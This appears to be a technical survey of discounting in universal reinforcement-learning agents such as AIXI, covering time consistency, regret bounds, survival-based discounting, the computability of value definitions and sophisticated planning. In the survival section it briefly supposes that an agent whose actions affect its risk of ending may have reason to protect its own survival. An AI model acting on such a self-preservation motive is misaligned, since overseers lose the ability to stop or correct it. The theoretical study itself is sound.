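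Evidence about people often concerns stationarity rather than consistency. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks. They give both answers on the same day, so the answers violate stationarity. The answers imply a later change of plan only if, in three years, these people will feel the same way about immediate money as they do now, which assumes time invariance.

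Halevy tested that assumption with economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between \$100 and various amounts, from \$99 to \$110, paid a week later. They did this once for an immediate \$100 and once for \$100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the delayed \$100 had become immediate, they made the second choice again. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 56 made time-consistent choices, and 15 of those violated both stationarity and time invariance. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had made stationary choices on the first day, so a single-day experiment would not have detected their inconsistency. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore one possible cause of broken plans, but a person can have hyperbolic-looking preferences on one day and still keep to a plan.

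The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. If someone wants wine on day 10 in particular, their preferences change when the date of the wine changes, but they do not disagree with their future self about day 10.

All of this assumes an agent that maximises an expected weighted sum of rewards, as AIXI does. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends Halevy's reasoning to rewards that arrive at a random time. It finds that other kinds of preference also meet the resulting consistency condition, so geometric discounting is not the only choice for an agent that doesn't maximise a weighted sum.

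### The objection to a special starting date

Power weights are time-consistent but not stationary, so by Halevy's result they can't be time-invariant, and the agent treats the same choice differently at different ages. Suppose an agent with the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$ chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 in ten steps. At step 1, the later reward has only 1.5% of the weight of the present one, so the agent takes the 0.5. At step 1,000, it has 98% of the weight, so the agent waits. The options are the same at both steps, and the agent's beliefs about them may be too, so the different choice comes only from the step count.

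Any time-consistent agent has the same problem as one with power weights, unless it discounts geometrically or not at all. A designer who wants the agent's foresight to grow with age has to give up either time invariance or the agent's ability to keep to its plans.

This is less of a problem when the starting date means something, as in an example from work on collective decisions. Suppose two people discount geometrically, one with a factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, and agree to maximise the average of their values. Step 0 is the date of their agreement, and the joint weight of step $t$ is $(0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2$. Step 1 has 70% of the weight of step 0, but step 11 has about 90% of the weight of step 10, because by then the more patient person accounts for nearly all the remaining weight. Their joint plan is consistent if they keep these weights, but not if they start afresh with equal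 shares at every step.

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also derives group preferences that are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* argues that time-invariant preferences are often a bad choice for a society, though it grants that individuals' observed choices can't settle the question.

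AIXI's first step is also meaningful because the agent begins to gather experience then, and an agent that has seen more may have better reasons to look further ahead. But this argument supports tying foresight to experience, which the number of steps measures only roughly, since an operator can restart the clock without erasing the agent's memory. The objection therefore doesn't show that power weights are irrational, but it does mean that the designer has to justify the choice of starting date as well. Geometric discounting is easier to justify when no starting date stands out.

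### When the weights are nearly consistent

An agent's discount weights may be slightly off because of rounding or because it looks only a limited distance ahead. By the characterisation theorem, even a tiny change in the relative weights makes the matrix inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter therefore also prove a continuity theorem, which bounds how much such an agent can lose.

Suppose that at every step the agent acts on whatever plan is best by its weights at that step. Its regret is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what it actually does, both measured by $d^1$. The distance between successive discount vectors is

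$$\Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty} \left|\,d_i^k - d_i^{k+1}\right|$$

For any tolerance $\varepsilon \geq 0$, let $t$ be the first step from which no policy can expect more than $\varepsilon$ of further value, again measured by $d^1$. If such a step exists, then

$$\text{regret} \leq \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}$$

If successive vectors differ by at most a billionth, for example, and nothing matters after step 1,000, the regret is less than a millionth.

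The proof moves from the original plan to the agent's actual behaviour one step at a time. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that matches the agent's actual behaviour before step $k$ and follows the plan that is best under $d^k$ from then on. Then $\pi_1$ is the original plan, and $\pi_t$ matches the actual behaviour until step $t$, after which the agent's choices can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. It remains to compare $\pi_1$ with $\pi_t$.

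These two policies take the same first action, so their expected rewards differ only from step 2 on, and by at most 1 at each step. Measuring the gap between them with $d^2$ instead of $d^1$ therefore changes it by at most $\Delta_{1,2}$. By $d^2$, $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$, so putting $\pi_2$ in place of $\pi_1$ cannot reduce the gap. The same two moves lead from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_3$ at a cost of at most $\Delta_{2,3}$, and so on. At the end the proof compares $\pi_t$ with itself, and the gap is zero. The original gap was therefore no larger than the sum of the distances. (The 2011 version of the bound has an extra term for the distance between $d^1$ and $d^t$, which this argument doesn't need.)

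Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent with consistent weights $\gamma_t$ that looks only $N$ steps ahead. Each time this window moves forward a step, one new weight enters it, so $\Delta_{k,k+1} = \gamma_{k+N}$, and the regret is at most the sum of the weights from step $N+1$ to step $2N$. For geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $N = 100$, this bound is about 0.11, or 0.6% of 18.9, the most that the best plan can be worth.

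For an undiscounted moving horizon of 100 steps, by contrast, each new weight is 1. The bound is 100, which is also the most any plan could earn, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This is why a limited search depth can be harmless for an agent that discounts but disastrous on the staircase for one that doesn't.

With power weights, a fixed search depth also becomes less safe as the agent ages. With quadratic weights and $N = 100$, the bound at step 1 is about 0.5% of the highest possible value. At step 1,000 it is 83%, because the weights hardly fall over the next 100 steps. An agent whose horizon grows with age therefore needs to search deeper as it gets older.

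The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Geometric weights written as $\gamma^{t-k}$ are time-consistent, so the regret is zero. But each distance $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ equals 1, so the bound grows with every step. The same preferences written as $\gamma^t$ have distances of zero. One should therefore rescale the vectors to match each other as closely as possible before using the theorem.

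No general bound of this form can be much better. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case where the regret is at least $(t-2)(1-\alpha)$ and the bound is $t-2+2\alpha$, for an arbitrarily small $\alpha$. With $t = 102$, both are close to 100. At each step the agent gives no weight to the present reward and full weight to those that follow, up to step $t-1$. It can claim a steady income at any time, but the income is slightly higher if it waits one more step. It always waits, so it ends up with nothing by the weights of step 1. The distance between successive vectors is about 1 for nearly every step, so the weights are far from consistent. The example shows that the separate losses need not cancel, even partly.

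*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) has a related theorem that links the size of an agent's violations of stationarity to the existence of a geometric discount function close to the agent's own, where close means that $\log(d(t)/\gamma^t)$ is small. This theorem concerns the shape of the weights on a single decision date, unlike the continuity theorem, which concerns what the agent loses when the weights change between dates.

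### Weights with an infinite sum

Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ grows without limit. As with undiscounted rewards, there may then be no best policy for the agent to plan or abandon. Lattimore and Hutter therefore assume that for every decision step $k$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\; \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbf{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The value still to come after step $t$ must shrink to zero as $t$ grows, whichever policy the agent follows. Weights with a finite sum always satisfy this, since the remaining value is never more than the remaining weight. For other weights the assumption limits the environments instead, to those where late rewards are small or stop altogether. With finitely many actions and observations, it guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

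The supremum over policies is essential. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter required only that the remaining value go to zero for each policy separately. The undiscounted staircase meets that weaker condition, because every policy either stops at some step and earns nothing afterwards, or never stops and earns nothing. Yet it has no optimal policy. The later condition, which takes the supremum, excludes the staircase because after any number of steps some policy still has an expected reward of almost 1.

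The characterisation theorem holds for infinite sums too, because the environments in its proof contain only one or two rewards. In other environments, hyperbolic discounting can give infinite values, and authors avoid this in different ways. Skalse and Abate mostly restrict themselves to environments that end after a limited number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter suggest the weights $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ slightly above 1, which have a finite sum and nearly the same shape but are still time-inconsistent. Moghimi and colleagues use the exact hyperbolic weights up to a planning horizon and geometric discounting after it, and they prove a bound on the performance lost through this approximation.

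## Discounting as the probability of surviving

A designer can derive discount weights from the agent's risk of dying instead of choosing them directly. Suppose the agent values a reward the same whenever it arrives, but may not live to receive it. The weight of each future step is then the probability that the agent is still alive at that step.

### A constant chance of ending

Suppose that after every step the agent's life ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. An agent that is alive at step $k$ reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-k}$. If $T$ is its last step, which it does not know, its expected undiscounted reward is

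$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{T} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-k}\, \mathbf{E}[r_t]$$

where $\mathbf{E}[r_t]$ on the right is the reward it expects at step $t$ if it gets there. The right-hand side is the geometrically discounted sum. As Tannira and Bettencourt note, researchers in reinforcement learning often interpret $\gamma$ in this way.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent has a 5% risk of ending after each step. Its expected lifetime, counting the present step, is 20 steps, which is its quasi-horizon. Its chance of still being alive first falls below one half after 14 steps, which is its effective horizon. Past survival makes no difference to the odds of future survival only when the risk is constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) calls this property memoryless. This is why a geometric discounter treats the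 same choice the same way at every age.

Other date-based weights correspond to other risks, as long as the weights never increase. The chance of reaching step $t$ from step $k$ is $\gamma_t/\gamma_k$, so the risk of ending just after step $t$ is $1 - \gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$. For the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$, this risk is $2/(t+2)$, which falls from two thirds after step 1 towards zero. A fixed lifetime means no risk of ending before step $m$ and a certain end just after it. The universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$ cannot be interpreted as a survival probability, because its weights sometimes increase over time.

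A moving horizon corresponds to an odd belief, in which the agent is certain at every step that it has exactly $H$ steps left.

All of this assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the risk. If they do, each policy has its own survival probabilities, and no single set of weights can stand in for them. (Such an agent may have reason to protect its own survival.)

### An unknown hazard

The risk per unit of time is called the hazard rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) gives the example of a lender, who should charge an interest rate that matches the borrower's risk of default but may not know that risk. Sozou (1998) showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate can produce hyperbolic discounting.

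In continuous time, an agent with hazard $\lambda$ survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the agent doesn't know $\lambda$ and has an exponential prior over it with mean $\kappa$. Its overall chance of surviving is the average over all hazards:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\kappa}\, e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{1/\kappa + t} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}$$

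With discrete steps and $\kappa = 1$, the prior makes every value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $\int_0^1 \gamma^n\, d\gamma = 1/(n+1)$.

The average falls more slowly at long delays because high hazards contribute little to it there. The chance of surviving ten steps is about 0.1% if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 60% if $\gamma$ is 0.95. An agent that survives ten steps therefore probably has a low hazard, so an eleventh step adds little risk.

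Fedus and colleagues brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). They showed that each policy has the same value under a prior over hazards as under the matching discount function. The discount function an agent is trained with therefore determines the range of hazards it is prepared for. According to Schultheis and colleagues, the paper's method solves the task for many geometric discount factors and then combines the results.

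Other priors give other curves. With a gamma distribution of mean $\bar\lambda$ and shape $n$, the survival probability is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\bar\lambda t}{n}\right)^{-n}$$

The exponential prior is the case $n = 1$. As $n$ grows, the prior concentrates on $\bar\lambda$ and the curve approaches a geometric one. A shape $n$ slightly above 1 gives the version of hyperbolic discounting with a finite sum that Lattimore and Hutter suggested.

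Schultheis and colleagues prove that a steady positive reward has a finite value only if the shape parameter exceeds 1. In terms of survival, an agent with the plain hyperbolic curve is certain to die eventually but has an infinite expected lifetime. An agent with hazard $\lambda$ lives for $1/\lambda$ on average, and the exponential prior puts so much weight on hazards near zero that the average of $1/\lambda$ is infinite.

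Hutter's quadratic discount also comes from an unknown constant hazard. Give the continuation probability $\gamma$ the prior density $2(1-\gamma)$, which favours dangerous worlds. The chance of reaching step $t$ from step 1 is

$$2\int_0^1 \gamma^{t-1}(1-\gamma)\, d\gamma = \frac{2}{t} - \frac{2}{t+1} = \frac{2}{t(t+1)}$$

which is the quadratic weight multiplied by 2. The high risk of an early end under this prior accounts for the agent's impatience when young.

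### What a survivor should believe

An agent that has lived for some time has evidence about its hazard, because long survival is unlikely if the hazard is high. Count time from 0, when the agent forms its prior. By Bayes' rule, an agent alive at time $k$ multiplies its prior density by $e^{-\lambda k}$. The result is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from $\kappa$ to $\kappa/(1+\kappa k)$. The chance of living on to time $t$ is then

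$$\frac{1/(1+\kappa t)}{1/(1+\kappa k)} = \frac{1+\kappa k}{1+\kappa t}$$

These are the original weights multiplied by $1+\kappa k$. This factor is the same for every $t$, so by the characterisation theorem the agent keeps its plans.

Take the earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, with $\kappa = 1$ and Monday as time 0.

| Decision | Weight of Tuesday | Weight of Wednesday | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
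|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday, after updating | 1 | 2/3 | 16 | 20 |
| Tuesday, with the curve restarted | 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 15 |

On Monday the agent gives itself a 1/2 chance of surviving the night. If it survives, its chance of surviving the next night rises to 2/3, and it waits for the 30 as planned. After it has survived $k$ nights, its chance of surviving the next is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The agent that restarts the curve on Tuesday ignores the evidence from having survived Monday night, so it goes back to a 1/2 chance and takes the 16.

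Sozou's argument therefore gives a good reason to discount steeply at short delays and gently at long ones on any single day, but no reason to abandon a plan.

The updating agent does treat the same choice differently as it ages. Offered 16 immediately or 30 a day later, it takes the 16 on Monday, when the delayed 30 is worth 15 to it, but would wait on Tuesday, when the delayed 30 is worth 20. This breaks time invariance for a good reason, since the agent has learnt something in between. This learning also helps to justify the starting date of quadratic weights, as the time when the agent began to collect evidence about its hazard.

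Fedus and colleagues' method cannot use this evidence, because its policy ignores elapsed time. Schultheis and colleagues criticise it for failing to model preference reversals. Their own method weights a reward at time $t$ by the chance of surviving until then given survival so far, so its agent doesn't abandon its plans either, though its choice between a given pair of delays changes with age.

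### When waiting pays

Tannira and Bettencourt (November 2026) derive the same hyperbolic curve from gamma-distributed hazards, as part of a more general rule. Under this rule, an agent should wait while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect when the two become equal.

On the staircase, stopping at time $t$ pays $t/(t+1)$, so the payoff's growth rate is $1/(t(t+1))$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ the discount rate is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$. The two rates are equal at $t \approx 3.9$, and the geometric discounter stops at step 4.

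In this account, an agent's preference sometimes changes because the agent is following its original plan. In one example, a reward grows in proportion to time and the discount rate is a constant 0.05, so the best time to collect is 20. At time 15 the agent prefers waiting until 20 to collecting at once, and at time 20 it prefers collecting at once to waiting until 25, as it planned from the start.

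The paper also gives reasons to doubt that survival explains most impatience. Mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe in people and animals. Uncertain rewards, risk aversion and living close to subsistence can all look like extra discounting. The paper does not derive quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which puts an extra penalty on every reward except the immediate one and does lead agents to break their plans.

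### AIXI's missing probability

AIXI has a hazard built into its beliefs, separate from whatever discount function the designer supplies. Its mixture covers every program that could serve as an environment, and some of these programs stop producing percepts, for example because they enter an endless loop. No algorithm can pick out all such programs, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities that it assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. A function with this defect is called a semimeasure. The shortfall after a history $ax_{<k}$ and an action $a_k$ is

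$$L_{\xi}(ax_{<k}a_k) = 1 - \sum_{x_k} \xi(x_k \mid ax_{<k}a_k)$$

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If no further percept arrives, the agent can take no further action. They prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability is instead assigned to entering a permanent state with reward 0, because a reward of 0 adds nothing to the sum.

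AIXI therefore weights a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma_t$ and also by the probability of living until then, which depends on what it does. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of 1/2 that the environment ends before the reward arrives. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, the two simplest policies have these values:

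- Always taking action 1 is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$.
- Always taking action 2 is worth $2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23$, because each step halves both the discount weight and the chance of being alive.

The value of death stays at 0 even if the designer changes the other rewards. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, always taking action 1 is worth $-2$ and always taking action 2 is worth $-1/3$, so the agent now prefers the dangerous policy. In an environment that never ended, the subtraction would lower both values by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

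Like the agent with an unknown hazard, AIXI grows more confident as it survives. Suppose every step in the true environment carries a 1/2 risk of death. The mixture also contains a safe twin, which gives the same percepts with no risk. The agent is twice as likely to survive each step in the twin, so each step it survives doubles the twin's odds against the true environment. If the twin's program is five bits longer, the twin starts with 1/32 of the true environment's weight, has equal weight after five steps and is 1,024 times as probable after fifteen.

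Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death goes to zero as it survives, even in a dangerous environment. The estimate is too low in such an environment, but few agents survive long enough to reach it. In the example, only one in 32,768 survives fifteen steps.

This confidence applies only to the actions the agent takes. If one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. It is equally likely to survive the safe action whether or not jumping is fatal, so surviving gives it no evidence about the jump, and it may keep believing that jumping would kill it.

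### Rewards received before the end

If an environment can end, the agent's value depends on whether rewards count when death follows them. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, which *On the Computability of AIXI* calls iterative, extends the expectimax formula by letting the last step go to infinity:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(ax_{<k}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{x_{k:m}} \left(\gamma_k r_k + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\right)\, \nu(x_{k:m} \mid ax_{<k},\, a_{k:m})$$

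For each $m$, the formula multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of a history that reaches step $m$. If a history ends earlier, even the rewards that the agent received before the end don't count. As $m$ goes to infinity, only histories that never end count. In this sense, the iterative value "conditions on surviving forever", as *On the Computability of AIXI* puts it.

The recursive definition adds the present reward to the value from the next step on, and weights both by the probability of the next percept. Written out in full, it is

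$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(ax_{<k}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k} \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \sum_{x_{k:t}} \gamma_t r_t\, \nu(x_{k:t} \mid ax_{<k},\, a_{k:t})$$

Each reward now needs only a history that reaches its own step, so later death cannot cancel it.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference between the iterative and recursive values with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The second gives a tiny reward, such as 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the iterative value chooses the second action because it assigns the first a value of 0, while an agent using the recursive value chooses the first.

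If the hazard is constant, with a 5% risk of ending at every step, the chance of reaching step $m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. Every policy then has an iterative value of 0, so the agent is indifferent between all its actions. Under the recursive value, however, the same hazard multiplies the designer's weights by $0.95^{t-k}$, as the derivation of geometric discounting would suggest.

The iterative definition comes from adapting minimax search, which looks ahead to the end of a game, to uncertain environments. The two definitions agree in environments that never end, so the choice between them does not matter for AIμ there, but it matters for AIXI because the mixture always has missing probability.

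### What an infinite horizon costs in computability

The two definitions also differ in how hard they are to compute. AIXI is incomputable under both, but some incomputable functions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge to the right answer. For functions one level higher, the program needs a halting oracle to do this. For functions two levels higher, it needs an oracle that solves the halting problem for programs that already have a halting oracle.

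Leike and Hutter prove that the levels in this table are upper bounds for the agents. A policy is near-optimal if its value is always within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

| Agent | Optimal policy | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | Two levels above limit-computable | One level above limit-computable |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
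| AIXI, recursive value, either horizon | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIμ, in an environment that never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |

An infinite horizon thus adds one level under the iterative value but none under the recursive one. The iterative value is harder to compute because it depends on whether a history continues forever. Suppose an environment runs a search before each percept and delivers the percept only if the search succeeds. A program that simulates this environment may produce a thousand percepts without determining whether the next search will succeed. To compute the recursive value, the program can add each reward as soon as its percept appears. Since rewards are not negative, it never has to subtract a reward it has already added, even if a later search fails.

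The gap exists for at least some universal computers. Leike and Hutter construct one for which no sufficiently near-optimal AIXI with the iterative value and an infinite horizon is limit-computable.

Finding an exactly optimal policy is harder because two actions may have the same value. Increasingly accurate estimates can show that two values differ, but never that they are equal. A near-optimal agent doesn't need to know, because either action is good enough. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can also shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, so settling for near-optimality loses little value.

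*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that if near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable, a program whose guesses improve the longer it runs can approximate it, and stopping that program after a set time gives a computable agent. The thesis prefers this agent to AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which follows the policy with the highest proven value among programs of limited length and running time. It says that AIXItl, unlike the cut-off program, does not converge to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter cite a later result that AIXItl does converge under certain conditions, including a strong enough proof system.

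### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. The missing probability may only mean that some programs in the mixture have stopped making predictions.

They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent considers every proper probability distribution that gives each set of histories at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These distributions can assign the missing probability to any continuation of the history. The agent values a policy by its expected reward under the worst of these distributions, a quantity called the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives no reward for ever, so the Choquet integral equals the recursive value.

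The two interpretations give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, above the value of the safe policy. Subtracting 3 from both rewards no longer changes the order of the policies, since it lowers every policy's value by 3.

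The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can also approximate the value from below. This is not possible in general with death and negative rewards. The advantage doesn't improve the result for near-optimal AIXI, because that result requires only limit-computable values.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept at each step so that they add up to 1, and so removes the risk of death altogether. They would like a philosophical justification for some such rule, but do not offer one. In the perilous environment, the choice of rule determines which of the two policies the agent prefers:

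| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only histories that never end count (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Death, with earlier rewards counted (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

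## Planning by an agent that knows its preferences will change

An agent with time-inconsistent discounting can't rely on its later selves to carry out its plans, so its best action now depends on what they will do. Strotz described a consumer in this position. If he doesn't notice the inconsistency, he keeps making plans and dropping them, and typically becomes a "spendthrift". If he does notice, he can either bind his future behaviour or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow.

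A planner who doesn't notice that its preferences will change is called naive, and one who plans around those changes is called sophisticated. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, traces both terms to the economist Robert Pollak in 1968.

At each step $k$, the naive agent takes the first action of whatever plan is best under its present weights $d^k$:

$$\pi_{\text{naive}}(h_{<k}) = \pi^*_{d^k}(h_{<k})$$

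Its behaviour therefore consists of the first actions of many different plans, and all of its selves may dislike the result. On the staircase, where stopping at step $n$ gives a single reward of $n/(n+1)$, a naive agent with a two-step window waits forever and gets nothing, although each of its selves would have preferred to stop immediately.

The sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players in a game, each with its own weights and control of a single action. Lattimore and Hutter show that both kinds of agent do equally well if the discounting is time-consistent, because the later selves then share the present one's preferences.

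### Why expectimax with a moving horizon is naive

With a window of two steps and a known environment $\mu$, Hutter's formula for the agent's action becomes

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} (r_k + r_{k+1})\, \mu(x_{k:k+1} \mid ax_{<k},\, a_{k:k+1})$$

The inner maximum predicts that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest expected $r_{k+1}$, since the agent will already have received $r_k$. But at step $k+1$, the agent will maximise $r_{k+1} + r_{k+2}$. On the staircase, the formula wrongly predicts at step 1 that the agent will stop at step 2.

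The same thing happens with longer windows. All the inner maximisations at step $k$ use the current last step $m_k$, although the next decision will use $m_{k+1}$. With a fixed lifetime the two are equal, so the predictions are correct.

A sophisticated agent replaces the inner maximisations with the actions its later selves will really take. Its policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\pi(h_{<k}) \in \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_t^k\, r_t \,\Big|\, h_{<k},\; a_k = a,\; \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

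The policy appears on both sides, because the best action now depends on later actions, which the same rule determines.

### A promise of 9 that delivers 5

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with two decisions. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 its weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 its weights on steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1.

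| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | $2\cdot4 = 8$ | |
| 1, 3, 0 | $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot3 = 5$ | $3\cdot3 = 9$ |
| 1, 1, 3 | $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot1 + 2\cdot3 = 9$ | $3\cdot1 + 1\cdot3 = 6$ |

The naive agent continues at step 1 because it expects to follow the path worth 9. At step 2 it prefers to take the 3, so it ends up on the path worth 5 by its original weights.

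The sophisticated agent uses backward induction: it starts from the last decision and works backwards. At step 2 it would take the 3, since 9 is more than 6. Continuing at step 1 would therefore lead to the path worth 5, so the agent takes the sure 8. It could get 9 only by preventing its later self from taking the 3.

Ordinary expectimax also works backwards, but it only needs to pass back one number from each history, the best value obtainable from there. An agent that knows its preferences will change has to pass back the whole expected stream of rewards, because each earlier self weights those rewards differently.

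### Subgame-perfect policies

A policy $\pi$ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self can gain by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. Formally, for every step $k$ and every history $h_{<k}$,

$$V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<k}) \geq V^{\pi'}_{d^k}(h_{<k})$$

for every policy $\pi'$ that differs from $\pi$ only at step $k$. The condition covers histories that the policy itself never produces. These matter in the example, where the agent takes the 4 because of what it would do at a step 2 that it never reaches.

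If the game has a last step, backward induction always finds an equilibrium. An endless game has no last step to start from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists. They keep their earlier assumptions that there are finitely many actions and observations and that the value from late time steps shrinks to zero.

1. For each $n$, set all rewards after step $n$ to zero. Nothing after step $n$ now matters, so backward induction gives an equilibrium $\pi_n$ of this truncated game.
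2. Only finitely many histories of each length are possible, so there are finitely many ways to act at step 1, and infinitely many of the $\pi_n$ must agree there. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. This gives a subsequence that converges to some policy $\pi$, in the sense that its members agree with $\pi$ for longer and longer. (Mathematicians say that the space of policies is compact.)
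3. Suppose that some self could gain an amount $\delta > 0$ by departing from $\pi$. Late rewards hardly affect its value, so in a long enough truncated game the same departure from $\pi_n$ would also gain nearly $\delta$. This is impossible, because $\pi_n$ is an equilibrium of that game.

The assumption about late value rules out the kind of jump that made the limit worthless for Hutter's infinite-horizon agent.

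### Several equilibria on the staircase

An agent with a two-step window has two equilibria on the staircase. If the self at step $k$ expects the next self to stop, it waits, because waiting gives it $(k+1)/(k+2)$ and stopping gives it only $k/(k+1)$. If it expects the next self to wait, it stops, because any later reward falls outside its window. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 in the equilibrium where the selves at odd steps would stop, and 2/3 at step 2 in the one where the selves at even steps would stop.

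The truncated games in the existence proof alternate in the same way. If rewards end at step $n$, the self at step $n$ stops, the one before it waits, and so on back to step 1. Even values of $n$ lead to one equilibrium and odd values to the other, so the proof shows only that a subsequence converges.

With a window of $H$ steps, the same reasoning gives $H$ equilibria, and in each one every $H$-th self would stop. The first stop can come at any step from 1 to $H$. A sophisticated agent with $H = 100$ therefore collects between 1/2 and 100/101, while a naive agent with the same window collects nothing.

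The agent needs a way to select one of these equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose, since it moves first, and that with $H = 2$ it should wait to get the 2/3. But the self at step 2 could use the same argument, since it would rather wait and let the self at step 3 stop for 3/4. If every self chooses the equilibrium again, the agent waits forever, like the naive agent. To avoid this, the agent has to choose once and keep to that choice, which is difficult for an agent whose preferences change.

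Lattimore and Hutter list the choice among equilibria as an open question, and consider this another reason to use time-consistent discounting. Asheim had already argued in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (1997) that consistent planning requires a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and proposed one.

They also say that each self values all equilibria equally if, whenever one self is indifferent between two policies, the others are too. This holds when the game has a last step, but the staircase shows that it can fail otherwise. If each self still gives full weight to the present and next steps, but gives the steps after those weights of 0.1, 0.01 and so on, no self is indifferent between any two stopping times. Both equilibria nevertheless remain, and they still give the first self different values.

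Economic models of saving can have many equilibria. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result by Krusell and Smith that a standard growth model has a continuum of equilibria when the saver discounts quasi-hyperbolically. In *Being serious about non-commitment*, Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) find that non-constant discount rates can leave the long-run level of saving undetermined.

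### Pollak's special case and a general difference

The game between selves is much older than its use for universal agents. According to Tyson, Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated planner contained an error, which Pollak pointed out in 1968. Peleg and Yaari in 1973 and Goldman in 1980 continued repairing it. Lattimore and Hutter credit all three papers with existence results in Strotz's setting. Their theorem extends these results to random environments and to any discount matrix, so the agent's weights may change with age in any way.

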